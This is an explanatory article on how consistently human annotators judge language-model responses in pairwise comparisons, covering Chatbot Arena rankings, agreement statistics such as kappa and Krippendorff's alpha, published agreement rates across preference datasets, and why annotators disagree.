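# How reliable human preference labels are for judging language-model responses, and what automatic text metrics add

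## How are model responses compared by human preference, and how is agreement measured?

In human preference evaluation, people compare language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, by choosing which of two responses they prefer. A person reads a prompt and two responses, usually from different models, and records a choice, called a preference label. Developers collect these labels because much of what people want from a chatbot, such as a cover letter or advice about a quarrel with a neighbour, has no answer key that a program could use to mark the response. But people differ in taste, attention and knowledge, so how far the results can be trusted depends on how consistently people choose and what their choices reflect. Researchers also score responses with automatic metrics, which are numbers a program computes without a human reading the text.

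### From a prompt to a ranking

The best-known comparison site is Chatbot Arena. It began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and by June 2026 it was a company, Arena, with annualized revenue of $100 million (Constantin, 2026, *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*). Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) describe the procedure in *Chatbot Arena*. A visitor types any prompt, and the site shows responses from two unnamed models side by side. The visitor can keep chatting until one model seems better, then votes for one of four options: the first is better, the second is better, tie, or both are bad. The site shows the models' names only after the vote, so a brand's reputation cannot sway it, and the operators discard conversations in which a model reveals its identity.

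The designers asked voters to compare responses instead of scoring them because they could not hold tens of thousands of strangers to one grading standard. People who would score the same response differently can still say which of two responses they prefer. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) supports that choice with evidence that voters became stricter about what was acceptable without changing their idea of which answer was better. The study covered 1.26 million Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that had not changed. "Both are bad" votes averaged 17.1% of the total, and their share rose by 1.71 percentage points a month for the same pair. The stronger model's share of the decisive votes showed no trend in 2024.

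Studies differ in the answers they let annotators give. Without a tie option, an annotator who sees no difference has to guess, and the guess looks like any other label in the data. Some studies also record how strong the preference is. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) uses a five-point scale on which 2 is a clear win, 1 a slight win, 0 a tie, and −1 and −2 the corresponding losses. Its judges are language models, but human annotators can use the same scale.

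On Arena, a conversation normally gets one vote, from the person who wrote the prompt. A paid study often shows each pair of responses to several members of its annotator panel, the people whose labels it collects. It then keeps the majority label, the choice most of them made. If three annotators choose A, A and B, the majority label is A, and any analysis that uses only that label leaves out the vote for B.

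*Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback* (Zhou, Song and Zanette, 2025) gives the standard definition of a win rate. Each comparison counts 1 if the first model's response wins, 0 if it loses and 0.5 if it ties, and the win rate is the mean over all comparisons. A model with 50 wins, 30 losses and 20 ties has a win rate of 60%, the same as a model with 60 wins and 40 losses, which is one reason to publish the number of ties with the win rate.

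Most leaderboards with dozens of models use the votes to place them all on a single scale. Chiang and colleagues use the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model a strength. If two models have strengths *a* and *b*, the first wins with probability 1 / (1 + e^(*b* − *a*)). Equal strengths give 50%, and a lead of one unit gives 73%. They choose the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable, which lets them rank two models that were never compared directly, through shared opponents. Each strength has a confidence interval, and a model's rank is one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above its own.

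Models with different ranks on Arena's leaderboard can be nearly tied. In early September 2026, Claude Fable 5 led the overall list with 1507 ± 5 points from 27,189 votes, followed by Claude Opus 4.6 with 1505 ± 4 from 72,099, according to *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary of Arena's tables on the Chinese technology site IT之家. The two-point gap is within the margin of error. On the usual Elo scale, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one, a two-point lead means an expected win rate of 50.3%. All of the top ten scored above 1492, so the leader would be expected to beat the tenth model in only about 52% of comparisons.

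### What the labels are used for

Developers use preference labels to train models as well as to rank them. To build InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who ranked alternative responses to some 33,000 prompts. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how the company used such rankings to train a reward model, a second model that scores responses, and then adjusted the language model to earn higher scores. Contractors preferred InstructGPT's responses to those of GPT-3, the model it started from, 85 ± 3% of the time. A separate group who had supplied no training data preferred them at about the same rate.

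A third use is to validate LLM judges, language models that a developer prompts to compare responses in place of a person. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, had five such judges decide 4,000 Arena comparisons that people had already voted on, then checked the verdicts against those votes. This kind of test treats the human label as correct, so an error in the label counts against the judge.

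Developers also treat the labels as evidence of alignment, which roughly means that a model behaves as people intend. Ouyang and colleagues use a common definition, in which an aligned model is helpful (it helps users with their task), honest (it does not fabricate or mislead) and harmless (it does not cause physical, psychological or social harm). The argument for using preferences is that people find these qualities easier to recognise than to write down as rules. For example, someone who asked for help is well placed to judge whether a response helped.

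What a preference label measures depends on the question the annotator answered. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic ran two separate tasks for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. In one, crowdworkers asked the model for help with ordinary text work and picked the more helpful and honest response at each turn. In the other, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful response. The researchers mostly let the crowdworkers decide what these terms meant. Reward models trained mainly on either helpfulness or harmlessness did much worse than chance at judging the other, so a label that only marks a response as "better" doesn't show which quality the annotator was judging.

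Honesty is the hardest of the three to judge by vote, because a reader who does not check a fluent false claim has no reason to mark it down. Bai and colleagues did not explicitly focus on honesty because they thought methods other than pure human feedback might work better for it. Ouyang and colleagues fitted their model to the "stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly their contractors and researchers, and did not equate these with human values in general.

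### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how consistently a measurement gives the same result, and validity is whether it captures what it should. A bathroom scale that always shows two kilograms too many is reliable but not valid. Similarly, if annotators always pick the longer response, their labels are reliable but are not a valid measure of which response is more accurate.

Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, link low reliability to random error, which makes results vary from one measurement to the next, and low validity to systematic error, which shifts every result in the same direction. Collecting more labels reduces the random error in an average but not the systematic error.

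Researchers can test reliability by giving the same pairs of responses to different people or by giving one person the same pair twice; *SPHERE* (2025), a guide to evaluating human-AI systems, covers both. Validity is harder to test. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) give the example of "helpful", which may mean informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. Each annotator could be perfectly consistent and still be judging something other than what the study intended to measure.

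### Percent agreement, kappa and alpha

The simplest measure of reliability between annotators is percent agreement, the share of response pairs to which two annotators give the same label. But two annotators who choose labels at random will also agree some of the time, and how often depends on the number of labels and how often each annotator uses each one.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Cohen described it as "the proportion of agreement after chance agreement is removed from consideration", in words that *Reliability in Software Engineering Qualitative Research through Inter-Coder Agreement* (2020) quotes. In symbols:

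kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is calculated by multiplying the share of times the first annotator chose an option by the share of times the second annotator chose it, then adding up the products for all options (*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, 2026).

Suppose two annotators agree on 65% of pairs, and each chooses A 45% of the time, B 45% and tie 10%. If each chose at random at those rates, they would both choose A on 0.45 × 0.45 = 20.25% of pairs, both choose B on another 20.25%, and both choose tie on 0.10 × 0.10 = 1%. Chance agreement is therefore 41.5%. Kappa is (0.65 − 0.415) / (1 − 0.415) = 0.235 / 0.585, or about 0.40, which means their agreement is about two fifths of the way from chance to perfect.

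If there is no tie option and each annotator chooses A and B equally often, chance agreement rises to 50%, and the same 65% observed agreement gives a kappa of 0.15 / 0.50 = 0.30. The last two rows below add a case where annotators choose one response more often than the other.

| How often each annotator chooses each option | Observed agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 45%, B 45%, tie 10% | 65% | 41.5% | 0.40 |
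| A 50%, B 50% | 65% | 50% | 0.30 |
| A 50%, B 50% | 85% | 50% | 0.70 |
| A 90%, B 10% | 85% | 82% | 0.17 |

Researchers can also change kappa by dropping ties after the labels are collected. In the first row of the table, kappa is 0.40 before any ties are dropped. If the annotators both call the same 5% of pairs a tie, removing every pair that either of them called a tie leaves 85 pairs in each hundred, with agreement on 60, and kappa is 0.41. If they never call the same pair a tie, 80 pairs remain, with agreement on 65, and kappa is 0.63. Two published kappas are therefore hard to compare unless both studies let annotators choose a tie and treated ties in the same way.

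Lopsided choices have the stronger effect. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), which uses social media commentary to track harms from AI, contains an extreme case. Two annotators checked the output of an automated pipeline and judged most of it correct, with high raw agreement. Yet kappa was 0.000 in subsets where one annotator gave every item the same label, because observed agreement then always equals chance agreement. For example, if one annotator always answers "correct" and the other does so on 95% of items, they agree on 95% of items, and chance agreement is also 1.00 × 0.95 = 95%.

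Statisticians disagree about whether this is a defect, as *Measuring agreement among several raters* (2023) recounts. Gwet objects that the formula treats all the labels as if people had assigned them at random, which they did not. Kraemer and colleagues answer that it is hard for any measure to be reliable when the items are nearly all alike. Both have a point. If response A deserves to win almost every pair, agreement on A tells us little about whether the annotators can spot the exceptions. Gwet's own statistic, AC1, estimates chance agreement differently and stays high in such cases. But *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) relays a warning that replacing kappa with AC1 changes the quantity being measured rather than correcting the old one. Both statistics calculate chance agreement from an assumption about how people would label if they were not responding to the items, because it cannot be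 observed.

In preference data, kappa can depend on whether labels are recorded by model or by screen position. Suppose one model is much stronger, and two annotators each choose it 90% of the time and agree on 85% of comparisons. Recorded by model, the labels are lopsided and kappa is 0.17. Recorded by screen position, with the two responses placed left and right at random, the same choices split about evenly and kappa is 0.70. Han and Kim computed kappa by position. It is sensible to report raw agreement alongside kappa, as *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) does.

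Krippendorff's alpha equals 1 minus the observed disagreement divided by the disagreement expected by chance. In the worked example that is 1 − 0.35 / 0.585, again about 0.40. Kappa uses each annotator's label shares separately while alpha pools them, so the two statistics differ when annotators use the labels at different rates. Alpha also includes a small correction for sample size. James (2026) explains in *Counting on Consensus* that alpha works with any number of annotators and with missing labels, which suits studies where nobody labels every pair. Alpha can also weight disagreements by size. With squared distances on the five-step scale, a disagreement between a clear win and a slight win counts as 1, and one between a clear win and a clear loss counts as 16.

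For both statistics, 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* repeats the common rule of thumb that kappa values above 0.6 are acceptable and values above 0.8 are strong, but James notes that such thresholds are not universally accepted. James also asks for confidence intervals, which can be wide. If the kappa of 0.40 came from 100 pairs, a rough 95% interval would run from 0.24 to 0.56.

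### Single responses and whole models

Agreement statistics usually describe how well annotators agree at the item level, where they judge single responses or pairs. At the system level, researchers compare whole models by averages over many items. Two annotators may often disagree on single items and still rank the models in the same order.

Han and Kim measured agreement on both individual votes and model rankings, using the same Arena comparisons of nine models, which form 36 possible pairs. One judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, had a kappa of only 0.27 with the human votes, yet its ranking put 34 of the 36 pairs in the same order as the human ranking. Errors in both directions largely cancel out when averaged. Another judge, GPT-6 Luna, had a kappa of 0.05 and matched the human order for 21 pairs, when guessing would match about 18. Luna favoured Anthropic's models much more than the voters did,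 and averaging does not remove this kind of bias.

A weak result on single items does not settle whether a ranking of systems is sound, and which judge looks best can depend on whether judges are checked on single items or whole systems. *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* (2025) found that the two kinds of check put automatic judges in substantially different orders. At both levels, researchers validate these judges by their correlation with human labels, and Chehbouni and colleagues caution that those labels may themselves lack validity.

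### Automatic metrics

Three older metrics can be computed without a human or language-model judge. BLEU measures the share of short word sequences in a response that also occur in one or more reference answers, written by a person or a strong model, and penalises responses that are too short. ROUGE is a family of overlap scores that originally measured how much of the reference a response covers. Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts a text, with lower values for more predictable text.

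Automatic metrics are appealing mostly for practical reasons. Zhou and colleagues point out that human evaluation is expensive even for large technology companies, and that frequent requests for feedback can annoy users. A program can compute BLEU or ROUGE for thousands of responses at almost no cost, without recruiting or training annotators. With the same settings, it also gives the same text the same score on every run, which no panel of annotators does, but that score can still be a poor guide to what readers prefer.

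## How often do people agree about which response is better?

When two people judge the same pair of responses and neither calls it a tie, they usually pick the same one 60% to 80% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. The range is wide partly because studies differ in whom they compare, which answers they allow and which pairs they leave out before calculating the rate.

### Early rates

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (OpenAI, 2019) reports some of the first agreement figures. Annotators picked the best of four texts, so random guessing would produce 25% agreement. The researchers agreed with each other about 60% of the time, but with their hired annotators 38% of the time on sentiment and 46% on summaries. Measured by kappa, which adjusts for chance agreement, 60% agreement with four options is equivalent to 73% with two.

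A year later, OpenAI's researchers agreed with each other at the same rate, 73% (± 4), when they compared pairs of summaries for *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). Their hired annotators agreed with each other on 72% of the training comparisons. The agreement rates between annotators and researchers exclude comparisons where either person was indifferent. Agreement ranged from roughly 65% to 85% across annotators and types of comparison, and was lowest for the least proficient annotators on the hardest comparisons.

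For InstructGPT, contractors ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, with ties allowed, so one ranking could give up to 36 pairwise labels. Ouyang and colleagues report that the contractors who produced the training data agreed with each other 72.6 ± 1.5% of the time. OpenAI had chosen them partly because their rankings matched its researchers' rankings, with a soft cutoff of 75% agreement. A separate group hired without this screening agreed 77.3 ± 1.3% of the time, so screening does not seem to explain the high rate.

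Bai and colleagues found that Anthropic's researchers agreed with its crowdworkers on only about 63% of roughly 320 comparisons, which they called poor agreement. The dataset had no ties and left out comparisons on which the crowdworker gave the weakest available preference, which should have made agreement easier. But Anthropic had selected crowdworkers for writing quality, not agreement, and had left "helpful" and "harmful" largely undefined. The researchers also suspected that the 320 comparisons were a poor sample, because their reward model predicted the labels several percentage points less accurately there than on the full test set.

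### How ties change the rate

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) shows that the agreement rate depends heavily on whether ties are counted. Six models answered MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions. Then 58 annotators, mostly graduate students, compared the responses in pairs and cast about 3,000 votes, each for one response or a tie. On the first turn, two annotators agreed 63% of the time with ties counted and 81% of the time without them. On the second turn, the rates were 67% and 82%.

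Agreement is still higher without ties after correcting for chance. If people use all the options equally, first-turn agreement is about 0.45 on kappa's scale with ties and 0.62 without them.

These annotators disagreed more often about whether there was a difference worth recording than about which response was better. In the published counts, the 63% agreement rate, which includes ties, is based on 721 comparisons between annotators, and the 81% rate, which excludes them, is based on 479. That works out to about 267 disagreements with ties and 91 without, so in about two thirds of the disagreements, one person saw a tie and the other chose a response. The share is nearly the same for the second turn.

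How often people use a tie option varies widely. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), annotators called 39 of 96 comparisons (41%) equally good. In MultiPref, a dataset described below, ties make up 26% of labels, according to *ResponseRank* (2025). Annotators given the same tie option can also differ in when they use it. *LLMAdBench* (2026) makes this point about LLM judges, where large differences in the use of ties change both raw and chance-corrected agreement.

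A study can avoid ties by forcing annotators to choose. NVIDIA did this for a dataset described in the next section, to discourage annotators from staying neutral and to make them look harder at small differences, though it also leads to some guesses. The choice between MT-Bench's 63% and 81% depends on how the figure will be used. A developer who wants to know how often a second opinion would match the first needs the 63% figure, which includes ties, because nobody knows in advance which pairs people will call ties.

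### Two datasets that keep individual labels

Many preference datasets can't be used to measure how often people agree, because they have only one annotator per item or publish only a combined label. *Whose Gold?* (2026) calls datasets that keep several people's labels for the same pair "scarce". In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied two of the largest, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, and released the individual HelpSteer2 labels, which NVIDIA had previously published only in combined form.

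MultiPref has 10,461 pairs of responses to 5,323 prompts. Two crowdworkers and two experts labelled each pair on a five-point scale (significantly better, slightly better, tied, slightly worse or significantly worse). Zhang and colleagues report 189 annotators in total, while *ResponseRank* reports 227. Agreement was low, with a quadratic weighted kappa, which weights disagreements by their squared size, of 0.268. *Whose Gold?* reports that even the two experts gave different labels on 50.1% of pairs.

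HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs of responses, each labeled by three to five people from a pool of roughly 1,000 US crowdworkers. The workers scored each response from 1 to 5 for helpfulness. Zhang and colleagues derived preferences by subtracting one score from the other, counting a difference of 0 as a tie, 1 as a slight preference and 2 or more as a significant one. Agreement on these preferences, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.389.

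Zhang and colleagues also counted pairs with "diverging preferences", where annotators disagreed about the better response and at least one of them had a significant preference. These made up 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2. In 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, each response had at least one annotator who significantly preferred it. Most of these splits seem to reflect differences in taste or unclear prompts more than mistakes.

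The 39% and 24% are hard to compare directly, because a larger panel is more likely to include someone who disagrees. Suppose each annotator independently has a 10% chance of choosing the less popular response. Three annotators will then split on 27% of pairs and four will split on 34%, even though the annotators are equally consistent. Kappa does not have this problem, since it is based on agreement between pairs of annotators.

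NVIDIA's own papers give much higher figures for HelpSteer2. In *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) report an initial kappa of 0.465 for the helpfulness scores of single responses. Kappa rose to 0.706 after they clarified the guidelines, removed annotators who often disagreed with others, and kept only the three closest scores out of up to five. They then dropped about 10% of the samples because the remaining scores were still too far apart, which raised kappa to 0.791. In total, NVIDIA and its vendor excluded about half of all annotations.

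Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, also asked annotators which response was better, on a six-step scale with no tie. Kappa for the raw labels was 0.489. Keeping the three most similar labels for each pair, and removing pairs where even those were far apart, raised it to 0.843. Then removing the 22% of pairs whose average preference rounded to zero raised it to 0.878. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), which covers the successor dataset, reports kappas above 0.8 in every subset and compares them with the earlier 0.878.

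The raw 0.489 is a better guide than the filtered 0.878 to what another group of annotators would do with the same pairs. The 0.878 is not an estimate of how often people agree, because keeping the three closest labels out of five would raise agreement even among people who labelled at random. The filtering may well make better training data, though, because a reward model learns little from a pair that splits its annotators evenly.

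### Six people and 120 pairs

In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges*, a small study from November 2026, Casu, Battiato and Cavallaro collected human labels to check six LLM judges. They report enough detail to trace where disagreement comes from. For each of 20 prompts, they arranged six models' responses in a circle and paired each response with its neighbours, which gave 120 pairs in total. Six colleagues, all unpaid volunteers, labelled every pair as a win for either response or a tie, without knowing which models had written the responses.

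One volunteer agreed with the other five less than they agreed among themselves (0.49 against 0.56), so the researchers left that person out. Krippendorff's alpha for the remaining five was 0.47. The exclusion raised alpha, but probably not by much. Six people form fifteen pairs, five of which include the excluded volunteer, so average agreement across all six would have been about 0.54. Alpha would have been about 0.44 if chance agreement stayed the same. The exclusion is still questionable in principle, because disagreeing with the others does not show that the volunteer was careless. That person may have had different taste or a different threshold for a tie.

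As in MT-Bench, ties caused most of the disagreement. In 63% of the cases where two of the five annotators differed, one called a tie and the other chose a side. When both chose a side, Cohen's kappa between annotators ranged from 0.59 to 0.83, with a mean of 0.68. The five called a tie on 23% of items. Nobody asked them to explain their choices, so the study cannot show how each person decided what counted as a tie.

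If 0.56 is the raw share of matching labels, which fits the published alpha, 100 comparisons between two of these annotators would break down roughly as follows:

| Outcome | Comparisons per 100 |
|---|---|
| Both prefer the same response | 47 |
| Both call a tie | 9 |
| One calls a tie, the other chooses a side | 28 |
| They prefer opposite responses | 16 |

When both annotators chose a side, they chose the same one about three quarters of the time. The kappa of 0.68 makes agreement sound stronger than that because of how the researchers coded the labels. They recorded each choice as a tie or the name of the preferred model, which makes seven possible labels across the study. Two people picking from seven labels at random would rarely match, and the published figures imply chance agreement of only about 17%. But each pair has only three possible answers. If the labels were "left", "right"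 and "tie", chance agreement would be about 35%, and the same choices would give a kappa of about 0.32 instead of 0.47.

Casu and colleagues also used the three answers directly to score each annotator against the other four, giving half credit when one person chose a tie and the other preferred a response. After correcting for chance, agreement ranged from 0.30 to 0.41. The best LLM judge scored 0.32 on the same measure, so it agreed with the annotators about as well as they agreed with each other.

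*STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), a study of persuasive arguments, shows the effect of coding. Its annotators agreed on 56.0% of comparisons, almost the same rate as the five volunteers, but alpha was only 0.118. Chance agreement was about 50%, so the annotators agreed only slightly more often than they would have by guessing.

The choice of statistic can also affect measured agreement. In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), three annotators compared 400 pairs of responses in dementia-care conversations, with a tie option. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two annotators, was 0.52, while alpha was 0.59. Alpha's sample-size correction is negligible with 1,200 labels, so the gap probably arose because alpha counted a tie against a win as a smaller disagreement than a win against a loss, while Fleiss' kappa counted them as equal.

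### Why nine annotators reached 0.967

*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, September 2026) reports far higher agreement. Nine annotators scored 300 responses from 0 to 100. The correlation between two annotators' scores averaged 0.967, and the lowest was 0.939. This doesn't show that these annotators were much more reliable than the volunteers who judged 120 pairs, because the two studies measured different things.

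Tiwari's annotators scored responses one at a time and never chose between two. Correlation measures whether two people's scores rise and fall together. If one person scores two good responses 80 and 82 and another scores them 82 and 80, the correlation across 300 responses hardly changes, but their preference labels for that pair would be opposite.

The rating scale cannot be the whole explanation, because HelpSteer2's annotators also scored single responses and started at a kappa of 0.465. The range of response quality probably matters more. All 300 responses came from a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, which is tiny by current standards. The questions covered facts, mathematics, reasoning, writing and following instructions, and half of the responses were 77 characters or shorter. A model like this gets some short questions right and fails others completely, and people can easily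 tell a correct answer from nonsense.

A simple model shows how much this can do. Suppose each score is the response's true quality plus some random error by the annotator. The correlation between two annotators is then:

correlation = variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error)

A correlation of 0.967 means the typical error is a little under a fifth of the typical difference in quality. If the same annotators made errors of the same size on responses whose quality varied only as much as those errors, the correlation would fall to 0.5.

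If quality and error both follow a normal distribution, two annotators whose scores have correlation *r* will agree on which of two randomly chosen responses is better with probability 1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π. A correlation of 0.967 gives 92% agreement. A correlation of 0.5 gives 67%, which is close to the rates in ordinary preference studies. So even very careful annotators could look mediocre when they compare responses of similar quality, as often happens with strong models.

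HelpSteer2 shows the same pattern within one dataset. Its annotators scored each response on five qualities, and their initial agreement was lowest on coherence, with a kappa of 0.169. Nearly all the responses were coherent, averaging 3.64 out of 4 in the final data, so there was little real variation for annotators to agree about.

The 0.967 compares one person with another, so averaging over annotators does not raise it. Tiwari also reports an intraclass correlation of 0.996, which is higher because it measures the reliability of the nine annotators' mean score. For *k* annotators with an average correlation of *r*, the reliability of their mean is *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*), which gives 0.996 for nine annotators and a correlation of 0.967. But nine annotators who correlated at only 0.5 would still reach 0.90, so high reliability for a mean is only weak evidence of how closely two individuals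 would agree.

The range of quality may not account for the entire gap. Tiwari reports human agreement only for all 300 responses together, so readers cannot check whether it was lower for writing, where taste should matter more than in mathematics. Tiwari also does not say who the annotators were or how they prepared.

### Which design choices raise or lower agreement?

The table lists the main results. The last column mixes percentages, chance-corrected statistics and a correlation, so its values cannot be ranked.

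| Source | Annotators and amount of data | Options and treatment of ties | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ouyang and colleagues | About 40 screened contractors; a separate unscreened group | Rankings of 4–9 responses, ties allowed | 72.6% screened; 77.3% unscreened |
| Bai and colleagues | Researchers against crowdworkers, about 320 comparisons | Two options, weakest preferences removed | About 63% |
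| *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* | 58 annotators, mostly graduate students, about 3,000 votes | Two options and a tie | First turn: 63% with ties, 81% without |
| Zhang and colleagues, MultiPref | Two crowdworkers and two experts per pair, about 10,000 pairs | Five-point scale, ties counted | Weighted kappa 0.268 |
| Zhang and colleagues, HelpSteer2 | 3–5 crowdworkers per pair, about 12,000 pairs | Difference between two scores, ties counted | Weighted kappa 0.389 |
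| Wang and colleagues, *HelpSteer2-Preference* | 3–5 crowdworkers per pair, 7,118 pairs after filtering | Six-step scale, no tie | Weighted kappa 0.489 raw; 0.878 filtered |
| Casu and colleagues | Five of six volunteers, 120 pairs, 600 labels | Two options and a tie, ties counted | Alpha 0.47 |
| Tiwari | Nine annotators, 300 single responses, 2,700 scores | Scores from 0 to 100, no comparison | Mean correlation 0.967 |

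Removing ties, weak preferences, outlying labels or dissenting annotators raises reported agreement, and so does choosing pairs with an obvious winner. In *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026), a study of grammar correction, four annotators judged 50 pairs on which three LLM judges had been unanimous and 50 on which the judges had split two to one. The annotators also agreed with each other more on the unanimous pairs, so a dataset that keeps only those pairs will show higher human agreement than the full set.

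People usually agree more often when the question is narrower. Crowdworkers for *Safe RLHF* (2023) agreed 69.00% of the time on which response was more helpful and 66.53% on which was safer, but only 61.65% when they gave a single overall preference. Two people giving an overall preference can see the same strengths and weaknesses but weigh them differently. Some qualities are also easier to judge than others. Students who labelled pairs for *RMB* (2024) agreed on 70% of helpfulness comparisons and 86% of harmlessness comparisons.

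A study can report higher or lower average agreement depending on its mix of tasks. *HREF* (2024) collected four labels per pair of responses from native English speakers with university degrees and compared each annotator with the others. Agreement averaged 67.0%, but ranged from 59.5% to 74.3% across 11 kinds of task.

Agreement rises further when annotators discuss their labels, because the labels are no longer independent. In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), three annotators decided whether a model was inappropriately agreeing with its user, and discussed the cases on which they differed. Their final labels matched 91% to 97% of the time, but the paper warns that this does not measure independent agreement.

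Comparing someone with a majority label also tends to give a higher agreement rate than comparing two individuals, because a majority cancels out some individual errors. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, using the most common label from three annotators raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%. This affects how to read claims that an LLM judge agrees with people better than they agree with each other. In *STATe-of-Thoughts*, the judge matched the human majority 72.0% of the time, while two people matched each other 56.0% of the time. A fair test would also compare a single person with the majority of the others.

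## Why do annotators disagree?

Researchers explain disagreement between annotators in two main ways. One explanation is noise, meaning that one response is better and an annotator who picks the other has made a mistake. The other is variation, meaning that people want different things from a response, so annotators can choose differently without anyone being wrong. If disagreement is mostly noise, a developer can find the better response by collecting more labels or hiring more careful annotators, whereas if it is mostly variation, extra labels only give a more precise estimate of how opinion is split.

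Agreement rates alone cannot show whether annotators disagree because they make mistakes or because they have different preferences. Suppose every pair has a better response and each annotator independently has a 75% chance of picking it. Two annotators will agree on 62.5% of pairs. Now suppose nobody makes mistakes, but in each pair 75% of people prefer one response and 25% prefer the other. Two randomly chosen annotators will again agree on 62.5% of pairs.

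### The case for noise

Random error is the most convincing explanation for disagreement when one response is plainly better. Ghafouri and colleagues give three conditions under which disagreement is mainly random error: annotators understand the question the same way, they hold stable views, and the labelling task records those views accurately. They think many preference tasks plausibly meet these conditions, particularly when the responses clearly differ in quality. For example, if one response names Canberra as the capital of Australia and the other names Sydney, a vote for Sydney is a mistake.

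Majority labels work well in such cases. If each annotator is right 75% of the time and they make mistakes independently, the majority of three is right 84% of the time and the majority of eleven 97% of the time.

Some training methods estimate how reliable each annotator is. *RE-PO* (2025) does this for MultiPref's annotators, and the resulting models scored higher on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark scored by an LLM judge, than models trained in the standard way. But a single reliability score can't distinguish a careless annotator from a careful one with unusual taste. The benchmark result can't either, because the judge could prefer the resulting models' responses in both cases.

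### The case for variation

*The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (Plank, 2022) makes a general case for treating differences between annotators' labels as human label variation, meaning plausible variation in how people label something. It can arise because an item is ambiguous, the annotator is unsure, people genuinely disagree or several answers are correct. Plank avoids the word "disagreement" because it implies that the different views cannot all hold. Plank treats errors, such as slips of attention, as a separate category.

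On this account, a single correct label makes sense for questions on which people nearly always agree, such as whether an image contains a bird, but often not for whether a comment is toxic. Plank cites earlier research on whether one sentence follows from another, which found plausible variation in at least 20% of the data. Preference labels are likely to vary more than these judgments about meaning and logic, because annotators are reporting what they like.

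Plank also warns that discarding contested items wastes data and can produce worse models. But the argument leaves open how much of the disagreement in any particular dataset is legitimate, and Plank lists separating errors from real variation as an unsolved problem.

Forcing people to pick one response can also make them look more divided than they are. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, illustrate this with the date of Malaysia's independence, which could be 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia. They asked 20 Malaysian participants to mark responses as acceptable or not. Each prompt had three responses, and three participants judged each set. On 79% of 107 prompts, at least two responses were each acceptable to a majority.

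The researchers attribute this to different cultural and historical viewpoints, but the 79% is weak evidence for that. Participants accepted 65% of all responses. If they had accepted responses at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more responses with majority support. The study does support the more modest claim that the losing response in a comparison is often good enough.

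Ghafouri and colleagues argue that people often answer without having a preference, or make up a preference on the spot. They may have none, for example, when comparing two routine greetings. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people who repeated their comparisons three days later chose the same side only 68% of the time. Annotators may also disagree because they understood "helpful" differently, in which case the developer should rewrite the question before collecting more labels.

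### Ten causes of divided preferences

To find the causes of disagreement, Zhang and colleagues read pairs from MultiPref and HelpSteer2 that they had counted as diverging. They drew up a list of causes from 100 randomly chosen pairs in each dataset. Three of the researchers then labelled 50 new pairs from each dataset, giving each pair every cause that seemed to apply.

The list has ten causes in four classes: underspecified prompts, response style, refusals and errors.

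| Class | Cause | What divides annotators | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Underspecification | Each response follows a different reasonable reading of the request | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Verbosity | How much detail to give | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format | When and how to use lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | Which piece of creative writing is better | 14% | 22% |
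| Style | Complexity | How much knowledge to assume | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal | Safety | Whether or how to decline a risky request | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal | Capabilities | Whether the model should say it cannot do the task | 4% | 4% |
| Refusal | Comply or refuse | One response does the task and the other declines | 5% | 4% |
| Refusal | Refuse or refuse | Both decline, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
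| Errors | Errors | False claims or broken output, which annotators may miss or weigh differently | 14% | 24% |

Verbosity was the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets. One MultiPref prompt asked, "Is a gold or silver necklace better for a gift?" One response covered considerations such as style and personal preference in 356 words, while the other said in 53 words that it depended on the person. A shopper with no idea what to buy might want the long answer, but someone who wants a quick opinion might find it tedious.

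In one HelpSteer2 prompt, the user told the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One response described itself in character as robust and scalable. The other displayed a database command line and asked what to do next. The user could have wanted either, so an annotator had to guess.

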